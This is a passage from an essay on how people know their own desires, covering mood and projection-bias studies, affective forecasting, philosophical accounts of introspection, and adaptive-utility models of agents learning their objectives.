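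Something that improves a person's mood can also make part of their life look worse by comparison. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review, describes an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their lives higher but were less satisfied with their own housing. The room presumably lifted their mood but made their dormitory look worse. A researcher who asked only about housing might have concluded that good moods lower satisfaction.

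Even answers about plain facts may be biased by conditions on the day. Sun and his colleagues matched weather records to about 44,000 answers from a Chinese survey that asked people their income in the previous year. People interviewed on a day that was hot for that week reported 581 yuan less than people interviewed on a cool one, when the average income was about 9,500 yuan. The heat couldn't have changed what they had earned the year before, so the difference would be a bias in their answers. The temperature on the day before or after the interview made no difference.

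Mood's role is less certain. Sun and his co-authors suspect that heat made people gloomy and that gloomy people remember their losses more readily. They report that heat lowered life satisfaction and that its effect on reported income was stronger among groups whose moods are more sensitive to heat, such as women. They argue against poor concentration as the cause because people did not leave more questions blank on hot days. But someone who is hot and distracted can answer every question and still forget a small source of income.

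When people are asked what they want right now, a bad mood may be part of what an accurate answer should reflect, as with the tired person asked about tonight's party. They may also have no settled opinion to fall back on, unlike when they are asked about their marriage. We therefore can't infer much about how mood affects these answers from evidence that it hardly affects life satisfaction.

### Passing moods and lasting ones

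People who are in a good mood when they answer a survey tend to be more satisfied with their lives. This doesn't show that the mood distorted their answers, because people with good lives are in good moods more often. Berlin and Fors (2017), in *The Association Between Life Satisfaction and Affective Well-Being*, separated lasting feelings from passing ones. In simplified form, they assumed that

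$$\text{mood now} = \text{usual mood} + \text{passing mood} + \text{error}$$

$$\text{reported satisfaction} = \text{satisfaction} + k \times \text{passing mood} + \text{error}$$

where *k* is the bias that Schwarz and Clore proposed. If people report both things at once, the same passing mood raises or lowers both answers and makes them look more closely related than they are. But a passing mood on one day should be unrelated to a passing mood weeks later, so repeated measurements can separate it from a person's usual mood.

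Berlin and Fors sent questions to the phones of 252 Swedes at intervals over seven weeks and estimated that life satisfaction correlated between 0.78 and 0.91 with people's usual mood. Earlier studies that didn't correct for measurement error had typically found correlations of 0.3 to 0.6. So people's answers about their lives match how they generally feel much more closely than those studies suggested. A person who wants to know whether her life is making her happy could likewise record her mood at random times for a few weeks before she decides anything.

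The average effect may be small even if mood strongly affects some people's judgments. If a bad mood lowered life satisfaction by one point in 20% of people and had no effect on the rest, the average fall would be only 0.2 points. Willroth and her co-authors looked for such differences by questioning 536 women daily, or several times a day, for two weeks. Life satisfaction closely followed current feelings in some women and barely changed in others. These differences were moderately stable. Women whose life satisfaction varied more tended to be more neurotic and in worse psychological health.

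Some of these women may have been responding to real events rather than misreading their feelings. A row with a partner, for example, can spoil a woman's mood and also give her a reason to rate her life lower. The study also doesn't show whether unstable judgments contribute to poor psychological health or result from it. It does suggest that the people most likely to seek help with a big decision may be those whose answers vary most from day to day.

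### Depression

Experiments with brief moods are a poor guide to depression. Askim and Knardahl excluded people with mental disorders, and their participants' moods had to last only a few minutes. A depressed person may feel low for months, so she can't check her judgment of her life by waiting a day, and she can't attribute her mood to a picture on a screen.

Low mood seems to affect how pleasant things feel as well as how people judge them. In *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness*, people whom experimenters had made sad and people already in a depressed mood both found the cues in a task less pleasant than people in a neutral mood did. The less pleasant people found the cues, the more inclined they were to take an ambiguous one as a sign of punishment. This link is a correlation, so gloomier judgments might also have made the cues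 less pleasant.

Mood is also related to what people expect. *Explicit and Implicit Affect and Judgment in Schizotypy* reports that people with social anhedonia, who get little pleasure from company, thought good events less likely to happen to them than a comparison group did. In both groups, people who felt better at the time were more optimistic (correlations of 0.42 and 0.21).

Neither study asked depressed people what they wanted, but together they suggest how depression could change the answer. A woman who expects to be turned down for a job, and to dislike it if she gets it, may sincerely say that she doesn't want to apply, even if she cares about that kind of work as much as she ever did. If depression has made her expectations too gloomy, the preference she bases on them will be a misleading guide to her values. Asking what she would want if she were sure of getting the job would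 at least remove the expectation of rejection from her answer.

### Mood and learning what one likes

So far, mood has mattered mainly when someone answers a question. It may also matter earlier, when people find out what they like. Eran Eldar and Yael Niv (2015) proposed that mood changes how large a reward seems when it arrives:

$$\text{perceived reward} = r \times f^{\,m}$$

Here *r* is the actual reward and *m* is mood, which runs from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The constant *f* measures how strongly mood colours a particular person's rewards. If *f* is 1, mood has no effect. If it is above 1, good moods magnify rewards and bad moods shrink them. The person then learns the value *V* of an option by moving it part of the way toward each perceived reward:

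$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(\text{perceived reward} - V)$$

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning.

Suppose *f* is 1.5 and two cafés are equally good, with a reward of 10 per visit. Someone always happens to visit the first in a good mood (*m* = 0.5) and the second in a bad one (*m* = −0.5). Each visit to the first feels like 10 × 1.5<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 12.2, and each visit to the second like about 8.2. After enough visits, she learns these values. If a friend asks her on an ordinary day which café she prefers, she will name the first.

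She is reporting her present preference accurately, but she is mistaken about the cafés, and she can correct that mistake only by visiting each of them in a variety of moods. Her mood on the day of the question didn't affect her answer, so reminding her of the weather or asking her again in a different mood won't help.

Eldar and Niv tested whether mood affects how people value things by having people play slot machines before and after a wheel-of-fortune draw that won or lost them a comparatively large sum. The draw did not affect the machines' payouts, but people who described their moods as unstable tended to value machines more highly if they had played them after a win, and less highly if they had played them after a loss. Because the effect was associated with unstable moods, many people may learn what they like with little distortion from mood.

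Eldar and Niv's simulations suggest that the effect can also reinforce itself. In a good mood, rewards seem better than expected, which improves the mood further. Expectations then rise too high, ordinary rewards start to disappoint, and the mood falls.

If depression shrinks rewards in the same way, it could also stop people from correcting what they have learned. Suppose someone normally values a walk at 10 and the effort it takes at 9. In a low mood, the walk feels worth 8.2 but the effort still feels like 9, so she stops going. When her mood recovers, she may still say that she doesn't enjoy walking, and she will have no recent walks to judge by.

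## Predicting what one will want in another state

Suppose a friend asks a woman who has given up walking whether she would like to join a walking holiday in July. She can truthfully say that the idea doesn't appeal to her now and still be wrong about whether she will want to go in July. She can't know by introspection what she will want then, so she has to predict it. The easiest way is to start from what she wants today and adjust.

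### Projection bias

People tend to adjust in the right direction but not far enough. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), call this projection bias and describe it with a simple formula:

$$\tilde u(c, s \mid s') = (1 - a)\, u(c, s) + a\, u(c, s')$$

Here *u*(*c*, *s*) is the utility a person will get from *c* in the future state *s*, *s*′ is her present state, and *ũ* is the utility she predicts. The constant *a* lies between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0, she predicts correctly, and if it is 1, she expects to want exactly what she wants now.

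Take a snack that is worth 8 to someone when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, and let *a* be 0.4. While hungry, she predicts that after lunch the snack will be worth

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 8 = 4.4$$

If the alternative is an apple that is always worth 3 to her, she will order the snack for after lunch and then wish she had ordered the apple. When she is full, she makes the opposite mistake and predicts that the snack will be worth only 5.6 when she is hungry.

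Asking her ten times while she is hungry won't remove this error, because it is a bias. If she knew her own *a*, she could correct for it by calculating (4.4 − 0.4 × 8) / 0.6 = 2. But Loewenstein and his co-authors warn that a single *a* is too simple. Someone may predict thirst well and addiction badly, or be worse at predicting hunger when full than fullness when hungry. They also assume that people don't notice the error while they are making it. A shopper may still know that she buys too much on an empty stomach and make it a rule to eat first, even if she can't predict her appetite any better on a particular trip.

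The authors know of only one case in which people may be wrong even about the direction in which their feelings will change. People expect to get used to noise, but they tend to find it more and more irritating.

### Mugs and snacks

People usually ask more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, owners of a coffee mug asked $6.37 for it on average, and people without one offered $1.85. The researchers then paid both groups for accurate guesses about the other. Owners guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses lie between the two actual prices and correspond to an *a* of about 0.45.

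A second experiment found the same kind of error when people made predictions about themselves rather than others. Participants looked at a mug, imagined owning it and said how much they would sell it for. When they later received the mug, they asked for significantly more.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, studied a state that everyone has experienced thousands of times. They offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam, to be delivered a week later. The employees chose in advance between fruit and less healthy snacks, such as chocolate bars and crisps. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and they knew which of those times the snack would arrive. There were 50 people in each of the four groups, and these shares chose an unhealthy snack:

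| | Delivery when hungry | Delivery when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose when full | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, since each row falls from left to right. But their present hunger also mattered, although it would have passed by the time the snack arrived. If people predicted correctly when choosing for the state they were already in, the correct adjustment for a change of state was 52 points, the difference between 78% and 26%. Hungry people choosing for a full self adjusted by 36 points, and full people choosing for a hungry self adjusted by 30. Treating these percentages as utilities gives an *a* of about 0.3 for the hungry people and 0.4 for the full ones. With groups this small, the difference between 0.3 and 0.4 means little, but the overall effect of present hunger is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.004).

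The experimenters used time of day as a proxy for hunger. The participants they counted as hungry made their choices near the end of a working day, so tiredness may also have contributed to the effect.

A week later, the researchers returned and let everyone choose again. According to the published switching rates, about 70 of the 99 people who had asked for fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Not all 70 necessarily mispredicted their appetites. Eleven people had asked for fruit while hungry, for a time when they would be hungry again, and nine of them switched, even though they could have predicted their later appetite from their current one.

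Read and van Leeuwen compare such people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They know what they will want but hope to choose better, like the person in Beshears and colleagues' example who plans an investment and backs out on the day. So someone who orders fruit may be accurately reporting what she wants her future self to eat, rather than wrongly predicting what she will feel like eating. Only the differences between the groups' advance choices are evidence of projection bias.

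### Arousal and craving

Sexual arousal is a stronger state than ordinary afternoon hunger. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, recruited 35 male students at Berkeley, 24 of whom answered the same questions in both an aroused and an unaroused state, at least a day apart. They did so at home on a laptop, and in the aroused session they masturbated while looking at erotic photographs. Answers ran from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). These are some of the averages:

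| Question | Not aroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you use one even if she might change her mind while you fetched it? | 86 | 60 |
| Would you tell a woman you loved her to improve your chance of sex? | 30 | 51 |
| Would you keep trying after your date said no? | 20 | 45 |

Arousal changed how willing the men said they were to take risks, but not their beliefs about the risk of pregnancy. When asked whether a woman can get pregnant if the man withdraws early, they gave the same average answer, 92, in both states.

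Some of the questions didn't call for a prediction, so a man who finds sweat more attractive when aroused may be right both times. The condom questions did, because they concern a future encounter in which he would presumably be aroused, whatever his state when answering. If the average is 88 in one state and 69 in the other, the men must have mispredicted in at least one of them.

Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the answers men gave while aroused are better forecasts of their behavior, but they can't confirm this because they did not observe what anyone did. Arousal might also have made the men more willing to admit things. The researchers reply that the embarrassing answers would then have shifted more than the harmless ones, but both shifted about equally.

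Ariely and Loewenstein's study included 24 men from one university, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis on the same question, found that arousal affected sexual decisions less than in the original study. Its physiological measures of arousal also did not match participants' own ratings, which is a concern because Ariely and Loewenstein relied entirely on such ratings.

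Craving for a drug seems to affect predictions in a similar way. In an experiment that Ariely and Loewenstein cite, people addicted to heroin said how much they would value an extra dose of their maintenance drug a week later. Those who had just received their regular dose valued the extra one about half as highly as those who were about to receive theirs. Since the extra dose was a week away, their current craving should have made no difference.

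### Coats, cars and air conditioners

Projection bias can be expensive when people buy things that last. Suppose a convertible will give its owner 100 days of use, worth 10 a day on average, so its total value is 1,000. It costs 1,100, so she shouldn't buy it. On a sunny day, however, driving it would be worth 16. With an *a* of 0.4, she values the car that day at

$$100 \times (0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 16) = 1{,}240$$

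and buys it. On a grey day, when driving it would be worth 4, she values it at only 760.

A shopper who undervalues a car on ten grey days can still come back, but if she overvalues it on one sunny day, she may buy it and find it hard to return. Loewenstein and colleagues show that projection bias therefore leads people to buy too many durable goods, even if their errors cancel out on average because their moods and the weather are as often below average as above it.

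Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for this error in orders of cold-weather items. They estimated that customers were 3.95% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. This effect is small, amounting to about eight more returns per 1,000 orders if 200 would normally come back.

The returns suggest that customers changed their minds. If cold weather only reminded people that they needed a coat, they would have no special reason to send it back. Another possible explanation for the returns is that cold days attract less keen customers, who send things back for the slightest fault.

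*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 40 million vehicle transactions and found that sales of convertibles and four-wheel drives depended heavily on the weather at the time. Buyers may have projected their present tastes onto later seasons. Another possible explanation is that they paid more attention to features the weather made noticeable, without mispredicting how much they would enjoy them.

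The working paper *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* favours attention and memory as the explanation for how weather affects sales of household appliances. Shops sold more air conditioners on hot days and fewer clothes dryers on hot, windy ones, while the weather had no effect on sales of appliances whose usefulness doesn't depend on it. On hotter days, people buying air conditioners also searched less and chose less efficient models. Projection bias could explain why they wanted one so much, but a person in a hot flat also has a good reason to buy quickly, since every day of searching is another hot day without one.

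### Forecasting feelings

People often decide what they want by imagining how it would make them feel. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert have argued that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them. In a study by Gilbert, Wilson and others, assistant professors expected a tenure decision to affect their happiness more than former assistant professors said it had.

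Illness produces a similar gap. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people who weren't patients predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute much of this gap to people underestimating how well they adapt.

But patients and healthy people may use the scale differently, like Ann and Ben with their grey discs. Loewenstein and his co-authors answer that the gap grew when researchers made the scale more precise, and that getting people to think carefully about adaptation sometimes brought their predictions closer to the patients' ratings. They also cite a study that followed the same patients over time, asking people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year ahead. Those who got a kidney later reported a worse life than they had predicted, and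 those who didn't reported a better one.

Even when the same people predict their feelings and later report them, an apparent error in prediction can come from a change in the question. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers often ask people how they will feel *about* an event and later ask how they feel in general. Suppose a voter predicts that she will feel 2 out of 10 about her candidate losing. A week after the defeat, she rates her happiness at 6 because she is having lunch with a friend. She might still have answered 2 if the researcher had asked how she felt about the election. Levine and her colleagues found that people predicted the intensity of their feelings considerably more accurately when both questions referred to the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that many studies without this flaw had also found the error.

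In *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, Kim, Adams and colleagues (2022) gave 133 students $10 each to spend that day, either on themselves or on someone else. In the morning, the students predicted how happy they would be immediately after spending it, and in the evening they answered a nearly identical question about how happy they had been. The predictions and reports correlated at 0.84, and neither group systematically overestimated or underestimated its happiness.

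The result shows that errors in forecasting feelings are not inevitable, but it is weak evidence about large events. Most students bought something like coffee or cookies and had plenty of experience of how that feels. The correlation is also suspiciously high. If the errors in the two answers were independent, their reliabilities would have to average at least 0.84, which is higher than the reliability of single questions about life satisfaction. Some students may have remembered their forecast and repeated it.

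Kim and her co-authors doubt that a wish to be consistent explains the match, because people in other experiments reported feelings that differed from forecasts they had made only minutes earlier. In one experiment, students predicted how they would feel on learning a test grade, and in another, people predicted their feelings about a five-minute conversation. The forecasts in both were clearly inaccurate, so a short delay and matching circumstances don't guarantee accuracy.

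### Whether hunger makes people impatient

People can underestimate a state's effect or expect an effect that isn't there. Many people would guess that being hungry, tired or short of a drug makes someone impatient in general. Researchers measure impatience as delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait for it.

*Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* (Downey, Haynes and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments on people and other animals and calculates 54 effects from 23 studies. The effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that deprivation made participants more impatient. Lack of sleep had effects close to zero, from −0.21 to 0.07, while opiate deprivation had moderate to very large effects, from 0.42 to 1.72. Results often conflicted even within one kind of deprivation. In older experiments on food, hungry participants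 sometimes chose the larger, later reward more often, sometimes less often, and sometimes equally often.

Downey and her co-authors think the literature has made the effect look more reliable than it is, because researchers who say that deprivation increases impatience have generally cited the same two experiments, both of which found large increases.

The large effects for opiates need particular care because participants only imagined being in withdrawal and chose between imaginary rewards, so their answers are predictions about a state they were not in. If projection bias was at work, real withdrawal would change their choices even more. But they may instead have given the answers they thought someone in withdrawal would give.

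Hunger can also make someone look impatient when her attitude to waiting hasn't changed. Suppose a snack is worth 8 to her when she is hungry and 2 when she is full. If she is hungry and can have one snack now or two after lunch, she will take the one now, because it is worth 8 and the two later are worth at most 4. She will do this even if she doesn't discount the future at all. Offering her money would test her patience better, provided she can't spend it on lunch.

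## How one could know what one wants: philosophical accounts

People who project their present tastes into the future seem to know what those tastes are, but philosophers disagree about how they know. A person might detect her desires by looking inward, look at an option and see whether it is desirable, make up her mind what to want, or infer what she wants from how she feels and behaves. Which account is right affects when we should expect her to be wrong.

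Two cases help to compare these accounts. In the first, from the philosopher Alex Byrne's *Knowing What I Want*, a man lies miserably on his sofa. He knows that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up, but he also knows that he doesn't want to go. In the second, a woman has played the cello in an amateur orchestra for years. After a sleepless night, nothing interests her, and when a friend asks if she wants to stay in the orchestra, she says no.

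The cellist's answer could be right about this morning's feelings but wrong about a lasting desire. People have many desires that they aren't feeling at a given moment. A medical student, for example, still wants to be a doctor while she is asleep. In the same way, the cellist may have a lasting desire to play the cello despite feeling no pull toward it this morning.

### Detecting a desire

In 1968 David Armstrong described introspection as the brain scanning itself. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a more specific version in 2003, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They picture a person's desires as representations in a "desire box". A monitoring mechanism copies a representation, such as "my father flies to Hong Kong on Sunday", adds "I desire that" to the front and stores the result as a belief. On this account, the desire exists whether or not the mechanism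 finds it, so a person can miss a desire she has or report one she lacks.

This account easily explains the man on the sofa. His mechanism detects no desire to cycle, and his high opinion of cycling doesn't affect what it detects. For the cellist, either the sleepless night removed her desire and her answer is correct, or she still has the desire and the mechanism failed to detect it. We can't tell which without knowing how the mechanism works.

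Alvin Goldman objects that Nichols and Stich don't explain how the mechanism distinguishes a desire from a belief, or a strong desire from a weak one. This is a serious gap, because people in the studies of homes reported fairly accurately how much each attribute counted. Byrne argues that if people knew their beliefs by reasoning but their sensations through an inner scanner, the scanner could break on its own. Someone might then learn that he had an itch only by noticing himself scratching, which never seems to happen. But Nichols and Stich think that people with schizophrenia monitor their own minds poorly while still reasoning well about minds in general, which would be some evidence for a separate mechanism.

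### Looking at the option

Gareth Evans pointed out that someone who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war answers by thinking about the world, not by examining her mind. Byrne turns this into a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe *p*. Someone who follows the rule can't be wrong about believing *p*, because by accepting *p* she already believes it. Byrne also proposes a similar rule for desire: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

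The rule refers to a desirable option, not the best one. A diner who would enjoy both an Indian restaurant and a sushi bar wants to go to both, though only one can be best. A poet may decide that the best thing to do is to have dinner with a bore who might otherwise refuse to publish his poetry, yet not want to go at all.

Unlike the rule for belief, this one can fail, because people don't want everything they consider desirable. Byrne thinks it works because wanting something and considering it desirable usually go together. If he is right, people should make mistakes mainly when one occurs without the other. For example, a person might say she wants the salad when she has only judged that it would be good for her.

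The man on the sofa should make this mistake, but he doesn't. Byrne's explanation is that the man doesn't apply the rule because he knows that he intends to stay where he is, that he can't do that and cycle, and that staying is neither desirable nor better than cycling. Ashwell (2012), in *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, replies that staying may be somewhat desirable, because the sofa is comfortable, and the man still knows that he doesn't want to cycle. Similarly, someone may think that having children would be valuable, feel no desire for them, and also see a lot of good in a life without them. Ashwell also objects that the man probably decides to stay because he knows he doesn't want to go, in which case he can't learn what he wants from his decision.

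Ashwell suggests that people tell what they want from how an option appears to them, which can differ from how they judge it. Another glass of wine can look attractive to someone who judges it a bad idea, just as two lines can look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. The bike ride doesn't look attractive to the man, so he knows he doesn't want it. This account explains his case better than Byrne's rule does, but it is less simple. People would need a capacity to see value in things, and Ashwell suspects that their desires would have to cause what they see, which would bring the account closer to inner detection.

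If the cellist still judges that playing is worthwhile, Byrne's rule leads her to say that she wants to stay, whereas going by appearances leads her to say that she doesn't. Ashwell compares a person who still values a hobby that no longer seems appealing with someone who shuts her eyes but still believes there is a tree in front of her. Similarly, a bad night may hide the cello's appeal without ending the cellist's desire to play it.

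### Deciding what to want

Richard Moran thinks a person ordinarily learns what she wants by settling what to want. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, explains this with the example of a woman who wonders whether she fears unemployment. She asks whether unemployment is something to be feared, weighs the reasons, and decides that it is. In deciding this, she both fears unemployment and knows that she does. She answers "Do I want this?" the same way, by asking whether it is worth wanting.

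On this account, she may fail to make up her mind, but once she has, she can't easily be wrong about what she wants. Moran accepts that people also have desires they don't endorse, such as a gambling addict's desire to gamble. He describes people as estranged from these desires and says they learn about them in some other way. Ashwell replies that when she wants to watch another crime drama instead of working, she knows it perfectly well and feels guilty because the desire is her own.

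The man on the sofa is a harder problem for Moran. He has concluded that the bike ride is worth wanting but still doesn't want it, and Moran's account doesn't explain how he knows he doesn't want it. Webber (2016) objects more generally that people can deliberate about their desires in this way only if they already have another way of knowing them.

The cellist could go over the reasons for playing and conclude that she wants to stay. This might be a sensible way to answer her friend, but it is more like deciding than finding something out. The decision could be good even if her old desire were gone.

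### Inferring a desire

According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which he set out in a 1972 review, people often learn about their own attitudes the same way they learn about other people's, by observing behaviour. They do this to the extent that their inner feelings are weak or hard to interpret. The most extreme form of this view conflicts with the studies of homes and films, in which choosers described their own priorities better than observers did.

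Lawlor thinks the evidence also includes a person's own thoughts and feelings. Her main example is Katherine, who is watching her young son sleep when the words "have another" come into her mind. She starts to notice that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn and feels something like envy when an acquaintance reveals a pregnancy. She tries out "I want another child" as an explanation. But she may then realise that the child she imagines is always just like her son, and conclude that what she really wants is to have him all over again.

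Lawlor gives two signs that Katherine has found the right answer. The answer explains why she keeps imagining these things, and it changes what she imagines next, so that she stops wondering whether she wants a child and starts wondering how to manage having one. Relief is a less reliable sign, because some people will accept any answer to be rid of the question.

Peter Carruthers applies the idea more widely. He thinks people are directly aware of inner speech and mental images, but have to interpret these to learn what they believe or want, much as they interpret other people. On any version of the inference account, people will misread themselves for the same reasons they misread others, because they overlook some of the evidence or explain it badly.

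The man on the sofa has good evidence that he doesn't want to cycle. His bike is right there, nothing is stopping him, and he hasn't moved. Byrne uses this evidence to explain how the man knows he lacks the desire, so Byrne's own account relies partly on inference from behaviour.

The cellist also gets the most useful advice from the inferential account. If a sleepless night makes everything seem dull, it explains why the cello seems dull too, so that dullness is little evidence that she has stopped wanting to play. Her years of turning up to rehearsals are better evidence of what she wants.

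People probably use several of these methods. According to *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, Quassim Cassam thinks self-knowledge ranges from the trivial to the substantial. Substantial self-knowledge takes evidence and effort, and other people may be in a better position to have it than the person herself. Byrne's rule is a plausible account of how someone knows that she wants a cup of tea, but Katherine's case needs an account more like Lawlor's.

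### Schwitzgebel on present experience

A person who infers her desires from her feelings has to know what she is feeling. Even Nisbett and Wilson trusted people to know their current sensations. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people make large mistakes even about what they are experiencing at that moment, and even when they reflect calmly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

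1. Careful people disagree about basic features of their experience.
2. They disagree about the experience itself, and not just about words.
3. They reach their answers in the way people normally reach judgments about their experience.
4. Their experiences don't differ in a way that would make them all right.
5. Many of them must therefore be wrong, and the same is likely to be true of other kinds of experience.

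One of his examples is a 2002 seminar where philosophers spent a week on the experience of thinking. At the end, 17 participants believed that thinking has a distinctive feel beyond mental images, and eight did not.

He also argues from the way people change their minds about their own experience. The eye picks out fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, but most people he asks say they see a wide area of their desk clearly all at once. When people attend to what lies outside that small area, most decide their experience was never as clear as they had thought. Schwitzgebel agrees with their revised opinion, but his argument doesn't depend on it being correct, because they were wrong either before or after.

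Schwitzgebel argues that it would be surprising if people's experience differed as radically as their descriptions of it, since they have much the same eyes and brains and behave in much the same way. Critics can deny that everyone's experience is alike, but his generalization from particular examples to experience in general is easier to challenge. He admits that people can hardly be wrong about a vivid pain or a bright red object in front of them, but says that relying only on such cases would bias the result.

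Bayne, in *Introspective Insecurity*, replies that some introspective judgments are much more secure than others. He and Maja Spener call the secure ones "scaffolded". A judgment is scaffolded if it rests on a readiness to make a matching judgment about the world (Bayne, 2015, *Introspection and Intuition*). For example, "I am having an experience of red" rests on a readiness to judge that something is red. Nothing similar supports an opinion about whether thinking has its own feel. If Byrne is right, "I want tea" is scaffolded too, because it rests on a readiness to judge that tea would be nice. Schwitzgebel's examples would then be a poor guide to how often people are wrong about simple wants.

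*On the Unreliability of Introspection* accepts that people's introspective judgments are often wrong, but attributes the errors to how people use their evidence. Suppose someone threatens a woman with a red-hot poker, then touches her neck with an ice cube, and she believes she feels burning heat. According to the paper, the cold sensation gave her good reason to believe she felt cold, but she failed to use it. Her report is still wrong, so this argument won't reassure anyone who has to rely on it. The argument does suggest that reports should be more accurate when nothing leads people to expect a particular feeling.

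Schwitzgebel suspects that people are overconfident about their experience because nobody can show them they are wrong. Desires are easier to check. As Byrne notes, a man who says he wants tea will normally drink it and look satisfied.

### Haybron on happiness

People often choose what to pursue by considering what makes them happy. Dan Haybron argues in *Do we know how happy we are?* that they may be badly mistaken about this. He takes happiness to depend on a person's emotional condition, which includes more than the emotions she is conscious of. He argues that some states, particularly moods, can greatly affect the quality of her experience even when she can't discern them. Someone might be slightly tense for months, for example, and realise it only when the tension lifts. People also make mistakes about how they felt in the past. Haybron concludes that serious, widespread errors are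 a real possibility, and that people may be worse at pursuing happiness than they suppose.

Haybron's claim about unnoticed moods is the most open to doubt, since it may seem odd that a feeling could matter to someone who doesn't notice it. *The experience and meta-awareness of pleasure* offers a comparison with reading. A reader whose mind wanders is conscious of her daydream, but it may be some time before she notices that she has stopped following the page. So people can have an experience without realising it, which makes the errors Haybron describes possible but doesn't show how common they are.

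In *What can we learn from happiness surveys?*, Skidelsky agrees that individuals can be wrong about their happiness. In Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Olga might have called herself deeply unhappy after her fiancé's death, although her natural cheerfulness would soon return. But Skidelsky doubts that people's reports could be generally wrong. Researchers trust the reports because they broadly agree with other signs of happiness, such as how often people smile. If the reports usually conflicted with those signs, we would have no reason to think they measured happiness, just as nobody would trust a thermometer whose readings usually conflicted with how hot or cold things felt.

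Skidelsky's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the reports are worthless, but it is compatible with much of what worries Haybron. If everyone overlooked the same amount of tension, happier people would still smile more, even though all the reports would be too high.

### Whether there is always a fact to know

Katherine may have no definite desire about having another child, even though she feels that she either wants one or doesn't, and that she has to find out which. Perhaps she lingers over baby clothes, dreads the broken nights and has never made plans either way. These facts together might not settle whether she wants another child, just as the number of hairs on a man's head might not settle whether he is bald. Her desire would then be indeterminate, which differs from ambivalence because an ambivalent person definitely has two conflicting desires. Lawlor observes that people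 rarely settle for "I don't know" or "I'm ambivalent", because they and others soon press for an answer. That pressure could lead Katherine to report a desire when she has no definite one, much as people seem to construct some preferences when a researcher asks for them.

Saying that one wants something can also help to make it true. Charles Taylor argues that people partly shape their emotions, and the desires connected with them, by putting them into words. Victoria McGeer compares self-knowledge to a driver's knowledge of where the car is going. Unlike a passenger, who can only predict the destination, the driver can make her own statement about it true. Someone who tells her friends that she is a committed vegetarian gives herself something to live up to, even if her commitment was weak when she spoke.

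A person's values may also differ from one part of her thinking to another. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but she still plans lunch by asking herself which of the two to have. That question can lead to a different meal than asking whether she wants something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha values a secular life and still values aspects of her religious one. If so, her report that she values a secular life would be true but incomplete.

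What counts as an error therefore depends on the kind of desire. If Katherine wanted a child before anyone asked, she is wrong to say she doesn't. If she partly creates the desire by declaring it, she isn't wrong just because the desire was weak beforehand, but she turns out to be wrong if it never takes hold and she keeps finding reasons to wait. She would also be wrong to say she had wanted a child all along, like the students who misremembered their views on busing. If her desire is indeterminate, "I haven't settled it" is accurate, and a firm yes or no would overstate how settled it is.

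The cellist would be right to tell her friend that nothing appeals to her this morning. But if she says she no longer wants to be in the orchestra, and then wakes up eager to play after a good night's sleep, she was probably wrong.

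## How an agent could learn its own objective

The cellist could treat this morning's indifference as one piece of evidence about what she wants, and weigh it against other evidence, such as her years of rehearsals. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have built models of agents that learn their own objectives in roughly this way. An agent is any person or machine that makes choices, and its objective is the utility function that its choices ought to serve. The models only apply if the agent has an objective to learn, so they don't help someone whose desire is indeterminate.

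### Trying things to find out

Decision theory normally assumes that people know their own utilities and are uncertain only about the world. In 1975 the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot dropped this assumption in a theory they called adaptive utility. Their agent assigns a probability to each utility function she might have. She makes a choice, compares how much she enjoyed the result with how much she expected to, and revises the probabilities.

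Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, gives the example of a shopper choosing between an apple, which she has eaten many times, and a banana, which she has never tasted. If θ stands for her true tastes, the value of an option *r* is its average utility over all the tastes she might have:

$$\bar u(r) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, u(r \mid \theta)$$

Suppose an apple is worth 5 to her, and a banana is worth 8 with probability 0.3 and 3 with probability 0.7. The banana's average is 4.5, so if she is buying lunch only once, she should take the apple. But if she is buying lunch twice, she should try the banana first, because she can then have whichever fruit she prefers on the second day:

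$$4.5 + (0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 5) = 10.4$$

Two apples would give her only 10, so her best first choice is the fruit she expects to like less. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, call this kind of exploration an investment that yields information.

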